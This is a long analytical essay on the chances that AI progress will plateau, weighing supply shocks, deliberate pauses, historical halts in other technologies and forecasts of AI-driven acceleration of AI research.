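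A shortage of beginners could do more lasting harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of the decline. If it continues, many software teams will have few people to replace their senior engineers, who will retire at about the same time, as the makers of Fogbank did.

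Unlike the Fogbank plant, an AI company can continue the work after the people who understood it have left. If a programmer forgets how to write a sorting routine, AI models can still write one. Forgetting becomes a problem if people lose the ability to do something that AI can't yet do well. The most likely example is research judgment, where METR found that models still lag. Researchers have usually acquired it through years of routine coding and failed experiments, and companies now give those tasks to models.

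Deskilling would take time. A researcher who was 35 in 2026 will probably still be working in 2046, far beyond the period that most AI forecasts cover. If models improve quickly, they may acquire researchers' judgment before people lose it. If models stop improving, companies will have a reason and the time to train people again. Deskilling is therefore more likely to prolong a plateau with another cause than to start one. It could erase the ability to build AI only if the skilled people and the working models both disappeared.

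### Chips, electricity and money

Knowledge is less likely to be lost when several rival companies have it, but this doesn't protect them against the failure of a supplier they all share. By common estimates, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, using machines from ASML. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over the island would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output.

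A war or blockade could cut off most new AI chips within weeks, but the chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working. In Meta's training run, faults in the chips or their memory caused about 200 interruptions, which among 16,000 chips is about 8% a year. As a rough estimate, about two thirds of chips would still work after five years at that rate, even if every fault were permanent (0.92^5 is 0.66). Old chips may fail more often than new ones, but companies could also salvage parts.

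A war over Taiwan is the clearest way for an outside shock to produce a plateau. If Taiwan's chip factories were lost, better algorithms could still raise performance on existing chips. But developers could no longer make each generation of models larger by buying more hardware, and research would compete with paying customers for the chips that remained. Replacing the factories would take years. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than four years in peacetime, and after an invasion there might be no Taiwanese technicians to send. The AI industry's dependence on Taiwan is worse in one respect than British potters' dependence on Roman roads, because potters in Gaul used different roads, while AI developers in many countries rely on the same Taiwanese factories.

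Shortages of electricity and memory are more likely than a war and much less severe. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in inventory because it had nowhere to plug them in. Developers responded by building their own gas power stations, but manufacturers of large gas turbines soon had years of orders to fill. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, and Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply AI customers. These reactions show that while buyers have money, a shortage usually delays their projects and raises the cost, and other users lose supply first.

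An investment crash would cut the funding for AI development. Britain and the United States sharply cut funding for AI research in the 1970s. In Britain this followed a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and large-scale public funding returned only in 1983. A second slump came in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. A few researchers carried on through both "AI winters", and some of the ideas they developed, including ways of training neural networks, later became central to the field. The slumps therefore delayed progress a great deal, but not much knowledge was lost.

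The crash of internet shares in 2000 had a different outcome because the internet already had customers. The Nasdaq fell 78% in two and a half years and many companies failed, but the number of people online rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Telecom companies went bankrupt, but new owners used their cables at low cost.

AI today looks more like the internet of 2000 than the AI of 1973. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters, so at least one leading company could fund some of its own spending. But investors are betting on far greater profits, and Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. If investors lost confidence, companies would probably first cut the next round of much larger data centres, on which the recent trend depends. A crash would almost certainly slow AI, and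 it might cause a plateau of a few years if better algorithms couldn't make up the difference. The chips and model weights would outlast the companies that paid for them, as the fibre-optic cables did.

### Pauses that people choose

Companies and governments could also slow AI on purpose. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic had delayed one part of its own development.

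Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

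Anthropic's pretraining delay probably has a tiny effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes AI forecasts. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay, while Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as a reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out.

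Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between finishing a much more capable model and using it to develop better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to this proposal too (ASI is artificial superintelligence). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter rule, under which a company may use at most 15% of its computing power to make its models more capable.

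| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
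| 15% cap from January 2027 | 1 year | The "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. But the delay stays fairly small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. The cap has a larger effect because it reduces the research itself.

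These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they are not independent. The group favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which gives it some reason to find the company's measures too weak. The model also assumes strong feedback from AI research to better AI. If that feedback is weak, superintelligence is further away and a waiting period does even less, because the unused model would have contributed little anyway. A six-week delay to one company's pretraining seems to matter little under any of these assumptions.

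Competition limits what one company can do alone. Six weeks is nearly half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. It describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A leading company has less to lose than its rivals from a limit on the pace of development that applies to everyone.

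*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. Other proposals go much further. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the same group to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan S, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research.

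An agreement like that could stop progress at the frontier for as long as governments enforced it. The Ming court ended Zheng He's voyages with a similar decision, and China had no other buyer for such a fleet. AI has many buyers in many countries, so a ban would need broad agreement and a way to monitor data centres. The concentration of chipmaking makes AI vulnerable to a war, but it would also make a ban easier to enforce, because a handful of companies know who bought the chips.

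A deliberate pause preserves much more of the capacity to develop AI than a war or an economic crash does. Researchers keep their jobs or can return to them, factories keep making chips, and safety work may continue to improve understanding of the models. If the world's computing power doubled every year during a two-year pause, developers would have four times as much when it ended, and AI might improve faster than before. A very long ban could cause skills to disappear if nobody practised them for generations, as happened with the skills needed to build Zheng He's largest ships. But nobody has seriously proposed stopping AI research for that long without review, and enforcers would also have to destroy every copy of the models' weights for the capability to be lost.

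A pause would also be poor evidence that the technology had reached its limits. Many forecasts, including *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A treaty that did so would make their dates wrong without showing that the forecasters had misjudged what AI could do.

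## How likely is an AI plateau?

Records of many modern technologies show that long halts in progress are common. Ancient gearwork and pottery can't show how often progress stops, because nobody measured them year by year. If AI follows the same pattern as the modern technologies, it has roughly a 15% chance of entering a plateau within the next four years. Evidence about AI itself suggests the risk is lower in 2027 and higher around 2030, when spending on computing power can no longer grow as fast as it has.

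### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The cruising speed of airliners rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses this as its example of stalled progress.

Sound travels at about 575 knots at airliners' cruising altitude, and air resistance rises steeply as an aircraft approaches that speed. Flying slightly faster would have used a lot more fuel and saved little time. Raising the speed from 500 to 550 knots shortens a flight of 3,000 nautical miles by 33 minutes. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Manufacturers concentrated on cost and safety, and flights became cheaper and safer.

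The speed record for jet aircraft also stopped rising, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the earlier rise to three or four technologies, starting with propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. After the last of them, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Faster flight was possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane that doesn't count towards the jet record, had reached about 7,270 kilometres an hour in 1967.

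In both cases, engineers knew how to go faster, but too few customers would pay for the extra speed. AI could plateau in the same way if customers preferred cheaper models to better ones.

### Eleven trends and their halts

The broadest count of such halts is *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its 11 series of measurements contain 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21.

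| Measure | Progress stopped in | Length of halt in the data (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of tractors | 1940 | 30 |
| Pulling power of locomotives | 1955 | 10 |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1933, 1943, 1960 | 5, 5, 10 |
| Highest altitude with a crew | 1935, 1970 | 16, 53 |
| Land speed record | 1909, 1939, 1970 | 12, 24, 27 |
| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 |
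| Brightest artificial light | 1943, 1976 | 17, 19 |
| Capacity of fibre-optic cables | 1985 | 5 |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 |
| Energy of particle accelerators | Never, but slowed in 1935 and 1960 | 5 and 20 of slower progress |

The total of 18 is slightly too high. AI Impacts describes only 16 real halts, and the average of 21 years is correct only if the two slowdowns in particle accelerators count as plateaus.

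Technologies could stagnate even after very fast progress. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times more intense in 16 years, but the record did not increase for the next 19 years.

AI Impacts suggests several possible causes for the halts, including physical limits, designs that engineers had already perfected, and changes in prices. Cheap fuel, for instance, reduces the incentive to build an efficient tractor. Four of the 16 halts began between 1939 and 1943, when governments were redirecting research towards the war, so the count already includes some outside shocks like those a conflict over Taiwan would bring.

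AI Impacts did its review informally, looking for flat stretches in the data without any statistical analysis. The shortest stretch it reports lasted five years, so it may have missed shorter ones, and a halt of two or three years would be enough to upset most AI forecasts. The technologies also aren't a random sample. Several come from a 1981 book on innovation, and most of the others come from AI Impacts' own search for sudden jumps in progress.

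### Did AI stop improving during the "winters"?

If the best AI systems had stopped improving during the funding slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s, those slumps would be the most relevant plateaus. Chess has the best continuous measurements from those years because programs played people with official ratings.

The best chess program of 1967 had a rating of roughly 1,500, typical of a keen amateur. By 1978 the best had reached about 2,000, and in 1983 Belle became the first machine to earn a master's rating, at about 2,250. Deep Thought reached about 2,550 in 1988. In 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. Over those three decades, the best programs improved by an average of more than 40 points a year, with no long flat stretch in either AI winter.

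Chess programs kept improving through the AI winters partly because their funding came from sources that the winters didn't cut. Bell Labs paid for Belle and IBM paid for Deep Blue, while ordinary computer sales funded the faster chips that let programs search more moves.

Progress in chess probably makes the AI winters look milder than they were. A program that searches through possible moves gets better almost automatically on a faster computer, which wasn't true of the translation and conversation systems of the time. Nobody kept a comparable rating for those systems, and some may well have plateaued. Today's language models also improve with more computing power, so chess is a better guide to them than to most AI of the 1970s.

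### Two ways to work out the odds

The figures from AI Impacts give a rough hazard rate, the chance per year that a trend still running comes to a halt. The 23 periods of progress add up to about 460 years (23 × 20), and AI Impacts counts 18 halts:

hazard rate = 18 / 460 ≈ 0.039

This is about 4% a year. The chance of a halt within n years is 1 − (1 − 0.039)^n, which is 15% for four years. Counting only the 16 real halts lowers that to about 13%.

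The calculation treats a young trend as no more likely to stop than an old one. It also measures a trend's age in years, which may be the wrong measure for AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, far faster than the resources that went into tractors or bridges. If a trend tends to stop once researchers have used up the easy improvements or the available money, AI could reach that point much sooner.

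Lindy's law needs no data from other technologies. It assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. A trend that is a years old will end within the next t years only if more than a/(a + t) of its life is already over. The chance of this is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22%, and within four years it is 4/11, or 36%. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years. (The post also says that it should last another seven years on average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.)

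The answer depends on when the trend began. Someone could reasonably start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom, or in 2024, when METR's time horizon began to grow faster:

| Method | Chance of an end within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate from 11 technologies | 8% | 15% |
| Lindy's law, trend since 2012 | 13% | 22% |
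| Lindy's law, trend since 2019 | 22% | 36% |
| Lindy's law, trend since 2024 | 50% | 67% |

A forecaster who uses the last row is claiming that the recent speed-up may not last, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will plateau.

Lindy's law also covers any change in the trend, including a sudden acceleration. If half of all changes were slowdowns, the 36% estimate would fall to 18%, close to the figure from the 11 technologies. But that share is a guess, and many slowdowns are much milder than a plateau.

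The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people began asking how long the trend would last only once it was going unusually well. Alexander recommends the law only to people who treat AI as a complete mystery, and he asks anyone with a theory of why progress will stop to present a model of it. That request is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that progress will continue.

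### An S-curve that failed within weeks

METR had rejected an S-shaped trend because it saw no slowing in its data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025.

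An S-curve of this kind rises fastest when it is exactly halfway to its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be much above four and a half hours. The newest model in the analysis dated from November 2025. By the time the paper appeared in early February, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours.

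The curve had looked convincing because it fitted the older data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this score squares each error in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate it. If the curve misses a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes, that adds 400 to the total. Predicting 8 minutes for a model that managed 4 adds 16, although the prediction is wrong by a factor of two. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which measures errors as proportions. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

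They also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. When the first curve levels off, the second continues the growth, so the total can look exponential for as long as new inventions keep arriving. If three technologies each supply a third of the growth rate, growth slows by a third of its original rate each time one matures, and it stops once all three have matured.

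This second model put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026 and showed a plateau soon afterwards. METR's November results don't fit that date either, since progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check. But Ge and colleagues said they were only showing how fragile the exponential forecast was, not offering a rigorous one of their own. Their point about new inventions still holds even though their dates were wrong. The jet speed record also rose through new inventions, until nobody paid for the next one.

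Alexander lists other forecasters who repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would level off, including the United Nations on falling birth rates and the World Energy Outlook on solar power. The list is one-sided because it leaves out forecasters who made the opposite mistake, such as the American officials in the 1960s who wrongly expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic airliners.

### Limits on money, data and ideas

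One way to try to improve on Lindy's law is to look at what AI progress depends on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth of "effective compute" into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same hardware. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year.

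Spending growth is the factor most certain to slow. The four largest American investors planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about $10 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's output. Bengio and colleagues report that chip and energy production could support the recent growth in training compute until around 2030, but they doubt that investors will keep paying if returns disappoint.

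Slower growth in spending would not by itself cause a plateau. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at their present rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3). If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same number of doublings in the time horizon, progress would continue at about 62% of its present pace, and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 129 days to about 208.

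The real effect would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If algorithms improved only 1.7-fold a year, the horizon would still double about every 11 months. For a real plateau, improvements in algorithms and hardware would also have to stop, or each tenfold increase would have to extend the horizon by much less than it does now.

Reinforcement learning may have given progress a temporary boost. It used so little computing power at first that companies could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. If a company quadruples its total and raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10%, reinforcement learning gets 40 times as much. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double, so a similar jump is no longer possible. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would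 probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

Developers may also run short of text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens that year. Training datasets have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and at that rate a developer would need the whole stock in a little over three years.

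Companies partly get around the shortage of data by training models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America explains that this method is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to hold back models' judgment than to stop all progress at once. The low scores METR gave models for judgment fit this idea, but a low score on a new test doesn't show whether models' judgment is still improving.

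Good ideas could become scarce too. Lin attributed the slowdown in Chinese farm tools to craftsmen having already found the easy improvements. Bengio and colleagues describe antibiotics similarly, with discoveries coming quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until researchers had exhausted what the existing methods could easily find. AI research must face the same problem to some degree, but research effort can grow fast enough to make up for it, as it apparently did in 2026.

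### Progress faster than the trend

A smooth forecast can also be too slow, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that this is already happening. The public part of its argument relies on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

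Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

We can't tell from public models alone whether the pace of progress has changed. As Mowshowitz points out, their scores also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace the same before and after. Only the scores of unreleased models are evidence against this. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts because the effect of a faster pace grows over time, while a single jump raises the trend line only once. If METR's time horizon doubled every 65 days instead of every 129, it would grow about 50-fold in a year instead of 7-fold.

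*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. But finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work.

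Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times, then settles on about 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and the square root is only a convenient assumption.

Cotra's reasoning also shows how the acceleration could fade. If each discovery is harder than the last, AI has to help researchers more every month just to maintain the new pace. If models stopped becoming more useful to them, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate, which would still be far from a plateau.

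Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders mostly can't check the second finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Most of this evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Naam compares benchmark results with ordinary research inside companies and finds that, for the same models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. AI may therefore be accelerating on benchmarks while its practical usefulness grows more slowly. Still, METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, and AI could hardly have had that effect if it were of little use in real research.

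### Scenarios and forecasts

Governments have mostly described possible futures without saying how likely each one is. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four, and Bengio and colleagues adopted them for the *International AI Safety Report*:

| Path | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | Airliner speed |
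| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can operate a computer but struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks with only general direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at intellectual work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

All four paths are plausible, according to Bengio and colleagues. The historical parallels help readers picture each path, but with only one example of each, readers can't estimate how often technologies follow it.

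The first path is already out of date because it has AI reaching fundamental limits soon after 2025. If AI plateaus now, it will be at a higher level than the OECD described. The third path may be too slow. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and at a doubling time of 129 days, METR's horizon would reach that length in June 2027. However, METR's measure is easier to satisfy because it covers mainly software tasks and requires success only half the time.

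The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five scenarios, none of which is a complete stall. Progress slows in two, continues in two, and speeds up sharply in one. Even in the slower scenarios, AI becomes more useful as companies find better ways to build it into products. Estimating the odds of each scenario was outside the project's scope. Leaving out a plateau is understandable in a document meant to prepare officials for disruption, and it doesn't show that the experts involved thought a plateau impossible.

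Researchers in surveys usually estimate when AI will reach some level, not whether progress will stop before then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND research organisation, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. The 2023 survey predates most of the progress that METR has measured, and changes in question wording can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years. A late date is also ambiguous, because respondents could expect either slow, steady progress or a plateau.

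A smaller survey cited by Bengio and colleagues asked whether AI would soon fit six years of progress into two years, which would be three times the old pace. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is now twice the old pace, and METR wouldn't be surprised if it were three times.

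Forecasters with detailed models of AI progress also underestimated its speed. Lifland and colleagues published forecasts less than three months before METR's report, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they later inferred from the report. They now put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Such a large error is a reason to trust the model less, whether it predicts fast or slow progress, but in this case it predicted progress that was too slow.

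None of these sources gives a probability for a plateau, so the 4% a year from older technologies is still the best starting point. The risk probably rises over time, because METR saw no obvious obstacle in the next year, while growth in spending has to slow down towards 2030. Chances of 2% in 2027, 3% in 2028, 5% in 2029 and 6% in 2030 would give a total of about 15%, the same as 4% a year. These yearly figures are guesses, and anything from 10% to 25% over the four years seems defensible, partly because the history of bridges and tractors is little help in estimating the chance of an international ban. In 2027, at least, progress is more likely to outpace the smooth forecast than to plateau.
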